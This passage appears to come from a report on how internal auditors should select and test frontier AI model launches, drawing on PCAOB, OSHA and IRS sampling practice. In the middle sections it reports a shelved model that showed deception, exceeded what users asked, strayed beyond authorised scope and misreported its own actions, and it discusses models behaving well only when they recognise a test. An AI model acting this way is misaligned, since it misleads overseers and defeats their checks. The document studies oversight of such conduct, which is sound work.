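Judgment also lets the auditor study each launch in more depth. With the 100 days in the earlier example, 16 launches get about six days each, enough to trace a failure to its cause. Suppose the auditor picks a launch that went ahead even though the version check found a mismatch. The auditor learns that an engineer used an override meant for emergencies, and that the override leaves no entry in the log that the safety team reads. The auditor still doesn't know how often this happened, but now knows that the control has a design flaw and where to look for other cases.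 If the deployment system records every override, searching all 60 launches may take an afternoon.

### Grounds for choosing a launch

Capability is the obvious basis for choosing a launch, but auditors who rely on it will return to the same few models every year. They can also consider how the company handled the launch, which may lead them to a minor revision as easily as a flagship.

| Ground | Where the auditor finds it | What to examine |
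|---|---|---|
| Rushed launch | Short gap between the evaluation report and the release, or a release date that moved forward | Whether evaluators dropped tests, and whether the approvers had time to read the report |
| Exception granted | Waiver log, chat messages, conditional approvals | Who allowed it, on what grounds, and whether anyone met the conditions |
| Past errors | Earlier audit findings, incident reports | Whether the promised fix works, especially if the same team ran the launch |
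| Stopped or delayed launch | Planned release dates compared with actual ones | Who stopped it, and what changed before it went ahead |
| Suspiciously clean record | Identical wording in sign-offs, approvals minutes apart, no objections all year | Whether staff made the records at the time |

The last ground has a precedent at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used to choose many of the workplaces it inspected based on injury rates that employers reported themselves. OSHA also added some workplaces that had reported very low rates or had not answered the injury survey, to check whether the reports were reliable, according to the online appendix to a study of the programme by Johnson and colleagues.

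Delayed launches deserve more attention than they usually get. If a safety reviewer held up a release for two weeks and then approved it, the auditor can compare the file from the day of the hold with the file from the day of approval. New test results or a tighter filter would explain the change of mind. If nothing in the file changed, the reviewer may have given in to pressure, and the signed approval alone would not show it.

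### A launch that never happened

A list of launches leaves out every model that the company decided not to launch, so a random sample from the list can never include one. An auditor who wants to see a case where the control blocked a launch has to look for it outside the list.

A public example from September 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company scrapped the model's planned October release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it had fallen short on safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back.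 It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on keeping to the authorised scope of a task and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

If a safety sign-off has approved 60 launches out of 60, its records can't tell us whether the approvers weighed the evidence or signed whatever reached them. A refusal is some evidence that they weighed it. Before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its tests were sensitive enough to show that the model was worse than the last one in particular ways, and the results reached people with the power to stop the release. They stopped it shortly before the planned date, even though OpenAI had reason to want the model on the market. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that its successor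 was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

The press accounts leave open most of what an internal auditor would want to know, including whether the prescribed process stopped the model or a few researchers did so by complaining loudly enough. Stopping the model was good either way, but it is evidence that the control works only if the process stopped it. The auditor would also look for the passing score on the two evaluations and the date when someone wrote it down. If nobody had set a score before the tests, the decision rested on judgment on the day, and the next model might be judged more leniently.

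An auditor could also compare the shelved model's results on the two evaluations with those of the models OpenAI released. If a released model scored as badly, OpenAI should be able to explain why it released that model. The auditor should also ask who used the shelved model inside the company before and after the decision. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users. If staff had been using the model for their work, it had already launched under the definition used for the invented developer, and its internal launch belongs on the list.

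A single refusal cannot show that OpenAI would refuse every model it should. Auditors should worry most about models the tests failed to catch, and a file on a model the tests did catch is of little help in finding them.

### How the PCAOB picks audits to inspect

The PCAOB relies heavily on judgment when it inspects accounting firms. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, it chooses most of the audits it inspects because it believes they carry a heightened risk of material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. It also considers factors such as economic trends, changes in a company's market value, and the inspection history of the firm and the partner. It picks the rest at random to keep the selection unpredictable. The inspected firm has no say in which audits are chosen.

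Inspectors also use judgment within each audit, reviewing only portions of the work, usually the most complex or error-prone areas. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) therefore warns that the audits it reviewed are not a representative sample of the firm's audits, and that results are not necessarily comparable over time or among firms. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026) adds that a report gives no assurance that a firm's work has no deficiencies beyond those described.

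The Deloitte report breaks down the selections by method. The table counts audits with the most serious kind of deficiency, where the PCAOB believed the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence. The 2024 total of nine comes from Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*.

| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based picks | Deficient among all other picks |
|---|---|---|
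| 2023 | 9 of 42 (21%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| 2024 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 0 of 15 |
| 2025 | 3 of 48 (6%) | 0 of 16 |

Most of the other picks are random, but a team that looks at emerging topics chooses three or four a year. Over the three years, risk-based picks accounted for 21 of the 24 deficient audits, but they were also three-quarters of all picks. Their deficiency rate was 15 per cent, against 7 per cent for the others. With so few deficient audits, chance could explain the difference, and in 2023 the two rates were the same. The figures are consistent with inspectors being good at picking out deficient audits, but they don't quite prove it.

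The random picks don't support a strong conclusion either. None of the 12 in 2025 had serious deficiencies, but even if they were a simple random sample of the firm's audits, the true rate of serious deficiencies could still be as high as 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Readers regularly take these rates as a measure of all audits. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, wrote that quality had improved across public company audits. The headline of Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) refers to brokerage audits in general, but the story's 66 per cent figure covers only the audits that the PCAOB selected. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) is more careful and explains that the PCAOB selects audits largely by risk.

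Changes in the rate over time are also easy to misread. The combined rate for the four largest firms was 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, then 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the chance that random variation produced the last drop at 1 in 14,000. That calculation suits random samples, but most of these audits were not chosen at random. Even if luck is an unlikely explanation, the rate could have fallen without any firm doing better work, because the PCAOB picked easier audits or its inspectors became more lenient. The post suggests that the regulator may have become laxer and that Congress should ask whether the selection process changed. At Deloitte, at least, the PCAOB chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random in both 2024 and 2025, but outsiders cannot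 check whether it judged risk in the same way.

The PCAOB has considered fixing this. Whitehouse (2015) reported that James Doty, then its chairman, asked whether some randomisation would support better inferences about how widespread deficiencies are. Board member Jeanette Franzel said a randomisation project would give a broader and more accurate picture of audit quality, according to *CFO* magazine. The PCAOB still selects some audits at random, but now explains this only as a way to make its selections unpredictable. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the current chair wants to revamp the programme, so it may change again.

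In an internal audit report to a board, "No deviations in the 16 launches tested; we did not test the other 44" is accurate. "A 100 per cent pass rate" is also true of the same work, but it will almost certainly mislead someone.

### How much better targeting can do

The best evidence on how much the choice of target matters comes from workplace safety. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme that ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year the agency listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates. When a local office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly picked which ones to visit. The researchers could therefore compare listed workplaces assigned for inspection with similar ones that were not.

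On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved by choosing differently from the same lists. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting those predicted to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they examined. The gains were similar when they built the rules only from data that OSHA would have had at the time.

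These lists were already a form of targeting, so the comparison is between crude and better judgment. OSHA's mistake was to rely on a single backward-looking measure. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same three researchers point out that a workplace with a bad past record is not necessarily among the most dangerous today. An earlier essay, The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), noted that choosing by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that complied fully, and missed dangerous firms that had underreported their injuries or had not yet had a serious one. A developer's auditor who chooses launches by capability score alone could likewise audit many safe launches and miss dangerous ones.

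Even poorly informed judgment can beat random selection. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a field experiment in India that doubled the pollution inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than before, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose. In the paper's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

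These results carry over to AI launches only in part. Both studies measured how inspections changed behaviour, not how many faults inspectors found. An auditor who wants the same effect might choose a team that launches every month over one that has finished its only project, because the first team will have a chance to use the advice. A developer with 60 launches also has too little data to copy the OSHA study's machine learning, which drew on thousands of workplaces. Still, the random visits in both programmes let researchers measure how good the targeting was, a comparison that an auditor who always follows a hunch cannot make.

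### Bias, preparation and missing reasons

Auditors may pick launches they already understand, or those with tidy records and cooperative staff. They may also avoid a powerful executive's project without noticing. The usual remedy is to choose a criterion before looking at the files, then test every launch that meets it. If 15 launches count as rushed and there is time to test only six, the auditor can have a computer pick them at random, as OSHA's software did within its lists. The auditor can then project the result to all 15 rushed launches, but not to the whole year's launches.

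Predictable choices create a different problem, because teams can prepare the launches they expect the auditor to test. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on its list until an inspector arrived. Internal auditors work in the same building as the people they examine, and a policy of testing every frontier launch is hard to keep secret and perhaps should not be secret.

Expecting an audit can lead a team to run a full evaluation, which is what the audit is meant to achieve, but it can also lead teams to write up the paperwork afterwards or neglect launches they don't expect to be checked. Evaluation logs and hashes that a system writes automatically are harder to fake than meeting minutes, so predictability matters less when the auditor tests a version check than when they test a sign-off.

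Adding a few random launches helps prevent neglect of minor ones. If the auditor tests the 16 riskiest launches and four random ones from the other 44, each minor launch has a one in 11 chance of selection. The random sample gives only a rough measurement, since four clean results would still be consistent with up to 18 deviations among the 44, at 90 per cent confidence. Auditors who want to favour risky launches and still project the result to all launches can give each launch its own selection probability, fixed in advance.

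Failing to record the reasons for a choice is the easiest weakness to fix and, judging by the FRC review of audit firms, a common one. In the inspections that the FRC reviewed, teams rarely recorded why they had chosen their key items. When they did, they generally cited size, and had typically taken everything above half of performance materiality, a working limit that auditors set for errors in the accounts. Nobody explained why half was the right threshold. Two of the seven firms gave guidance almost exclusively on size, while two others gave much fuller guidance on risk factors. The FRC did find good practice in one review, where the team understood the population, chose items by risk and documented its conclusions.

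Auditors could easily come to cite "frontier tier" without further explanation, as financial auditors do with half of performance materiality. A usable record would name the selection criterion, the date the auditor chose it, every launch that met it and any of those the auditor left out. It might take an hour to write. If the criterion was that a launch was rushed, next year's auditor could then check whether rushed launches had more deviations than the rest, and drop the criterion if they didn't.

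## Testing every frontier launch

Both stratified plans tested all four of the invented developer's frontier launches, and an auditor who chooses launches by risk would start with the same four. Testing all of them ensures that the sample didn't leave out a bad frontier launch. The control could still fail at the next frontier launch, and the auditor's test may have been too weak to detect a failure at one of these four.

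### Why a tier of four needs a complete test

The PCAOB considers cases where auditors cannot justify any sampling to be rare, but a tier of four frontier launches looks like one of them. It fits two of the examples in *AS 1105* of when to test everything, because the tier is small and the risk is too significant for a partial test. If one of the four launches has a deviation, a random sample of three has a 25 per cent chance of missing it. Three clean launches therefore cannot rule out a single deviation at 90 per cent confidence, so the auditor has to test the fourth.

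After that, the sampling risk for the tier is zero, provided that the company's list is complete and its tiers are right.

### What follows from one deviation

One deviation in four launches is a rate of 25 per cent. The rate has no margin of error because every launch was tested, and it is far above any tolerable rate an auditor would borrow from accounting. The auditor's next step is to find out what went wrong.

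Suppose a company ran the biological evaluation of a frontier model on an earlier version than the one it released. The auditor learns that engineers retrained the model nine days before launch to fix a fault, which left the evaluators time to repeat only the cyber tests. If everyone forgot to repeat the biological tests, the company needs a better checklist, but if a manager knew they were out of date and went ahead, the auditor should look at her other launches too.

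To judge severity, the auditor can ask the evaluators to run the missing tests on the released version, and can look up who had access to it in the meantime. A reassuring result means the launch probably did little harm, but the deviation still counts, because nobody at the company knew on launch day what the result would be.

The auditor then looks for other launches with the same cause, meaning any launch in any tier whose model changed after its evaluation began. If the deployment logs show seven, the auditor tests all seven. If records disagree, for instance about which version the evaluators tested, the PCAOB requires auditors to do the work needed to resolve the disagreement and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit.

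A single fault can affect launches over most of a year. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the filters that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. An auditor who found such a gap while examining one launch would have to assume that it affected every launch in those months until they found otherwise in the logs.

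### Past launches and the next one

If all four launches are clean, the auditor can report that staff carried out the evaluation as prescribed at every frontier launch this year. But a board about to approve next year's flagship model wants to know how likely the process is to fail next time.

To answer that from the four results alone, the auditor has to treat them as independent draws from a process that fails with a fixed probability p. The chance of four clean launches in a row is then (1 − p)⁴. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

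(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 1 − 0.473 = 0.527

A process that fails at 53 per cent of launches would still produce four clean launches in a row one time in 20. A process that fails at one launch in five, a rate no board would accept for its most dangerous models, would do so 41 per cent of the time.

More launches lower the limit slowly.

| Clean launches in a row | Years needed at four a year | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
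|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 53% |
| 8 | 2 | 31% |
| 12 | 3 | 22% |
| 29 | more than 7 | 10% |
| 59 | almost 15 | 5% |

AI developers are unlikely to keep the same launch procedure for seven years, let alone fifteen. If the invented developer replaced its evaluation suite after the third launch, only the fourth launch is evidence about the process for the next one, and the limit rises back to 95 per cent.

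The calculation is optimistic even when the procedure stays the same, because the models change. According to the same blog commentary, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure improvement. Staff could repeat a saturated evaluation exactly at the next launch and learn almost nothing.

The four launches may not be independent either. One conscientious evaluation lead may have chased the missing results every time. In that case, the four clean launches are mostly evidence of her diligence, and the auditor should ask who would chase missing results after she leaves.

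Evidence about how a control works can predict its future reliability better than a longer run of clean launches. Suppose the company's release software blocks any model that lacks a matching evaluation record. The auditor can try to release a dummy model without one, check who can override the block, and confirm that nobody has changed the code since the last launch. The forecast then holds until somebody changes the code. This works much better for an automated check like this one than for a safety sign-off, which depends on people's judgment under pressure.

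### What a complete test can still miss

An auditor can examine every item and still reach the wrong conclusion. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, which paragraph .11 of *AS 2315* defines as all the audit risk that is not due to sampling. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.) The auditor may choose a test that does not suit its purpose. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. The auditor may also have the right document but fail to recognise the error in it.

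Reading an evaluation report cannot reveal a dangerous ability that the evaluators never tested for. An auditor without the right training could also misread the results. They might see that a model scored 12 per cent on a set of virology questions and not notice in the logs that it had refused to answer most of them. The low score would then mostly reflect the model's refusals, which a determined user might get around, rather than what it knows.

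How much an auditor can detect depends on the test. Confirming a report's date, scope and model version might take half a day and establishes that somebody did an evaluation. Rerunning the evaluation requires access to the released version, computing time and someone who knows how to run the tests. If the auditor repeats the company's scripts, a match shows that the recorded scores are genuine, but any weakness in the prompts will carry over. To find out whether the evaluators tried hard enough, the auditor needs a specialist who writes new prompts, gives the model better tools and allows it more attempts.

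Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so before a rerun the auditor should decide how large a difference in scores counts as a discrepancy. Even when every launch is tested, there is still sampling risk if the auditor reruns only some of a launch's tasks. If the evaluation has 400 tasks and the auditor reruns 40 of them at random without finding a discrepancy, up to 27 of the 400 recorded results could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence.

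Suppose one of the four frontier evaluations was seriously weak. The detection probabilities in this table are invented, but their order is probably right.

| What the auditor does | Chance that the test notices the weakness | Chance that the audit finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that a report exists at all four launches | 5% | 5% |
| Reruns the evaluation, with new prompts, at two launches chosen at random | 80% | 40% |
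| Reruns the evaluation, with new prompts, at all four | 80% | 80% |

The auditor in the second row is eight times as likely to find the problem as the auditor in the first row, even though only the first could report complete coverage of the frontier tier.

A rerun can test both whether staff followed the procedure and whether their answer was right. The PCAOB lets financial auditors design such dual-purpose tests but requires them to evaluate the two kinds of error separately. Separating the errors is useful for a launch too, because staff may have followed the procedure fully and still got the model's abilities wrong.

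The PCAOB also holds that firms can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level through planning, supervision and proper conduct of their work. That may be true of invoices, but it is hard to believe for dangerous-capability and alignment tests, where specialists disagree about what a good test is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

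Rerunning a developer's tests would not fix some of their weaknesses. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about evaluation awareness, the possibility that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. An auditor who repeated the alignment tests on such a model would see the same good behaviour. This case fits the PCAOB's rule that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

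### Doubts that remained after METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much doubt can remain after outsiders look closely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than it had from outside.

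This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A reader might reasonably suspect that the doubts came from lack of access.

A deeper review makes that less likely. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). This review covered a different risk, AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

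An internal auditor who checked whether staff wrote the risk report, covered the required subjects and got the right approvals might well have found no deviations. METR disagreed about whether the evidence supported the conclusions. If current models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do much damage, that reassurance will no longer hold for later launches as models improve.

### Testing at launch or at year end

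The stratified plan gives each frontier launch 10 days. Raising that to 25 would take another 60 days, which is all the time the plan has for the other 28 launches. A developer with twelve frontier launches a year could give each only about eight of the 100 days in the audit plan by Gomez and colleagues.

Finding qualified auditors may be harder than finding time for the audits. Someone who can judge whether a biological evaluation was rigorous probably works for the developer's evaluation team and so cannot audit it independently. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in auditor capacity among the conditions for their proposal to work. They expect automation to lower some costs, but others will remain, and costs rise with the level of assurance.

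Auditors also have to decide when to test. If they test at launch, they can find a skipped evaluation before the model does any harm, while the logs still exist, the people involved remember what they did, and the company hasn't retired the model. But if one auditor spends 25 working days on a launch and the company waits for the result, the release slips by five weeks. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro within six weeks, and waiting for such a review of each would have taken fifteen weeks.

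If a company needs an auditor's approval before every launch, the auditor also becomes part of the launch process and is badly placed to judge independently whether that process works. The auditor's presence can distort the evidence too. The PCAOB warns that people may perform a procedure differently when someone is watching, and that an observation is evidence only about the moment it was made.

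Waiting until year end avoids most of this. The auditor can compare all 60 launches without delaying any of them. But by then a model released in January without a proper evaluation has been in use for eleven months, and the company may have deleted the logs or shut the model down, so nobody can rerun the tests.

A sensible compromise is to collect the evidence at launch and test it in the following weeks. On launch day, the auditor copies the evaluation logs, hashes and approvals, and gets the company to keep the released version available. The company can launch on schedule and still receive the auditor's report soon enough to withdraw a hosted model or restrict access to it. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so for those the auditor has a strong case for finishing at least the basic checks before release.

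Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for outside auditors. The auditors would periodically examine in depth things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and use automated monitoring for things that change constantly, such as a system's configuration. Major changes, including new releases and serious incidents, would each trigger a review. Reviewing each major change suits frontier launches because there are few of them and every one is a major change. The invented developer would have four reviews a year, plus any that follow an incident.

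They also want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A launch finding might hold only for the released version of the model, with the tools and filters it had on the launch date. If, three months later, the company lets the model run code unsupervised, the finding lapses and the auditor has to look again.

Without such conditions, readers can easily apply a finding to the wrong models. METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July but appeared almost four months later. By then Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after the review came out. Reviews on a fixed schedule have the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI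 during a single month. It allows a comparison across companies that a review of one launch cannot, but it does not cover models launched in April.

### What the audit laws cover

Illinois is the only US state whose law requires independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The Illinois audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report.

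SB 315, as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, applies these duties to large frontier developers, meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. So the audit covers the company's framework, and the law seems to leave the auditor to decide how many launches to examine and how to pick them.

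According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a separate duty requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report also summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. These reports would give the auditor a public list of frontier launches, and testing every one would be a natural way to check whether the company followed its framework. But the list would depend on what the company considers a substantial modification, and it might omit launches to the company's own staff, even though the framework has to cover the risks of internal use.

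Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to examining every frontier launch because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably see models that are never released to the public.

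All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois's audits could continue alongside them. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic might not have allowed those audits. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

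## Giving riskier launches a higher, known chance of selection

After testing all four frontier launches, an auditor with time for 16 tests has 12 left for the other 56 launches. If all 12 go to substantial updates, the minor launches have no chance of selection and the auditor cannot project the results to them. The auditor can avoid this by giving riskier launches a higher chance of selection, as long as every launch's chance is above zero and fixed before the draw.

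### Dividing by the chance of selection

An auditor could test all 4 frontier launches, and give each of the 12 substantial updates a 2/3 chance of selection and each of the 44 minor launches a 1/11 chance. The expected number of tests would then be 4 × 1 + 12 × 2/3 + 44 × 1/11 = 16.

To estimate the total number of deviations, the auditor can use a formula that Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952, which *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) sets out. Each deviation in the sample counts as one divided by its launch's selection probability, p:

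estimated deviations = sum of 1 ÷ p over the tested launches with deviations

A deviation adds 1 to the estimate at a frontier launch, 1.5 at a substantial update and 11 at a minor launch.

A minor launch with a deviation has a 1 in 11 chance of selection and adds 11 to the estimate when selected, so it adds 1 on average, which is its true contribution. The same holds for any known probability above zero, so the average estimate equals the true number of deviations however strongly the auditor favours risky launches. If a launch with a deviation has no chance of selection, the estimate is too low on average. If the auditor picks a launch on a hunch during testing, its selection probability is unknown, so nobody can calculate how much its deviation should add.

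The auditor could get the same probabilities from a stratified plan that tests 4 + 8 + 4 launches. But the formula also lets launches in the same tier have different probabilities. Suppose the developer had rushed eight of the 44 minor launches. The auditor could give each of those a probability of 1/4 and each of the other 36 a probability of 1/18. The auditor would still test four minor launches on average, two of them rushed. A deviation would then add 4 at a rushed launch and 18 at any other minor launch.

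The simplest way to apply individual probabilities is to have a computer decide at random, separately for each launch, whether to test it. The number of tests then varies, with a variance equal to the sum of p × (1 − p) over all launches, where p is a launch's probability of selection, according to *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016). For the original probabilities this gives a standard deviation of 2.5, so an auditor who planned 16 tests could easily have to do 19. Drawing exactly eight updates and four minor launches keeps the number of tests fixed.

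### Why the estimate swings

Each deviation the auditor finds at a minor launch adds 11 to the estimated total, which is 18 per cent of the 60 launches. Suppose the control failed at three minor launches and nowhere else, and the computer decides separately whether to select each launch. In 75 per cent of samples, the auditor finds none of the three and estimates zero. In 23 per cent the auditor finds one and estimates 11, and in 2 per cent the auditor finds two and estimates 22. The estimates average 3, which is the true number, but any single sample gives either 0 or at least 11.

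The standard deviation of this estimate is 5.5, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of 16. If the three deviations were at substantial updates, the standard deviation would be 1.2, and if they were at frontier launches it would be zero. By favouring risky launches, the auditor gets a more precise count of deviations among them and a much less precise count among minor launches.

That trade suits an auditor who cares mainly about harm. In the earlier example with one frontier deviation, a random sample of ten gave an estimated harm weight of either 0 or 600, when the true figure was 100. If every frontier launch is selected with probability 1, the estimate is always 100. A deviation found at a minor launch adds only 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 to the estimate.

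The auditor could go further and make each launch's probability of selection proportional to its harm weight. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) describes this method. As in the stratified plans, the frontier launches are certain to be selected, and the auditor recalculates the probabilities for the others. With 16 tests and weights of 100, 5 and 0.1, each substantial update has a probability of 0.93 and each minor launch about 1 in 54. Finding deviations at two minor launches would then give an estimate of 107 deviations among only 60 launches. Very small probabilities can make the estimate vary enormously, so a minimum such as the 1/11 used here is safer.

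### What random tax audits add to targeted ones

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random and targeted audits side by side. The targeted audits examine specific issues and go more often to returns that a scoring model rates as likely to need a large correction. The random audits, run by the National Research Program, check a stratified sample of about 15,000 returns a year almost line by line. The IRS uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax individuals underreport, and it also uses them to build the scoring model.

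Random audits can show whether targeted audits focus on the right cases. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses the IRS's random audits to estimate that the share of taxpayers who understate their tax rises steadily with income, and that the largest corrections are in the top tenth by income. Yet the IRS's audit rate spiked in the lowest income groups, where the agency relied heavily on audits by mail before it paid refunds. Results from targeted audits are a poor basis for comparing income groups because the IRS had already picked those returns for their risk.

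The drawback of random tax audits is that many find nothing. From 2006 to 2014, about half led to a correction of less than $200, and critics object to the burden on people who had paid what they owed.

Random selection also cannot make up for a weak examination. The IRS adjusts its results for errors that its examiners missed, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The adjustment raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO criticised the IRS for not studying why its examiners might be missing so much.

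### Using one sample for both purposes

Henderson and colleagues asked whether the IRS could choose one set of audits that both finds a lot of unpaid tax and gives an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the audit result for every return. Each year, a selection method could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results only after a delay. They repeated the experiment on 20 random subsets of the data.

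Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. The method can automatically select the returns with the highest predictions. It then groups the others into bins with similar predictions, gives bins with higher predictions a higher chance of selection, and picks returns at random within the chosen bins. Every return therefore has a known probability of selection, so the Horvitz-Thompson formula applies. Returns selected automatically count once, as frontier launches do in the earlier example.

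| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| One-tenth random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| One-tenth random, estimate from that tenth | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
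| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more tax | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found over three times as much unpaid tax as random audits and about as much as the best methods, with overlapping confidence intervals. Its estimates were almost right on average but varied much more than those from random audits. The paper reports that the less variable version had 1.7 times the variance of a random sample, but the figures it compares are standard deviations, so the variance was about 2.8 times as large.

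In any single year, the third method in the table would probably have come closer to the truth, despite its bias. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias will be small. Their objection seems right for an auditor of launches too. The researchers could measure the bias only because they had an audit of every return, and an auditor who has tested 16 launches has no full set of results to compare the estimate with.

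Even so, picking 10 per cent of the audited returns at random cut the estimate's average error to 6 per cent, from 16 per cent when only the returns with the highest predictions were audited. Another reason to audit some returns at random is the effect on taxpayers' honesty, which the experiment did not measure for either approach.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor can also save work by deciding during the audit when to stop. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who wants to know what share of the money in a ledger is misstated. The auditor wants a 95 per cent confidence interval at most 5 percentage points wide, after checking as few transactions as possible. An AI system has estimated how much of each transaction is misstated, but nobody knows how accurate its estimates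 are for this company.

How the auditor uses the scores depends on how far they can be trusted:

- With no useful scores, the auditor picks transactions with chances proportional to their recorded value.
- If the scores are accurate to within a known margin, the auditor makes the chances proportional to value times score.
- If their accuracy is unknown, the auditor selects by value and uses the scores only to adjust the estimate. The method learns during the audit how well the scores match the real errors, and largely ignores them if they don't.

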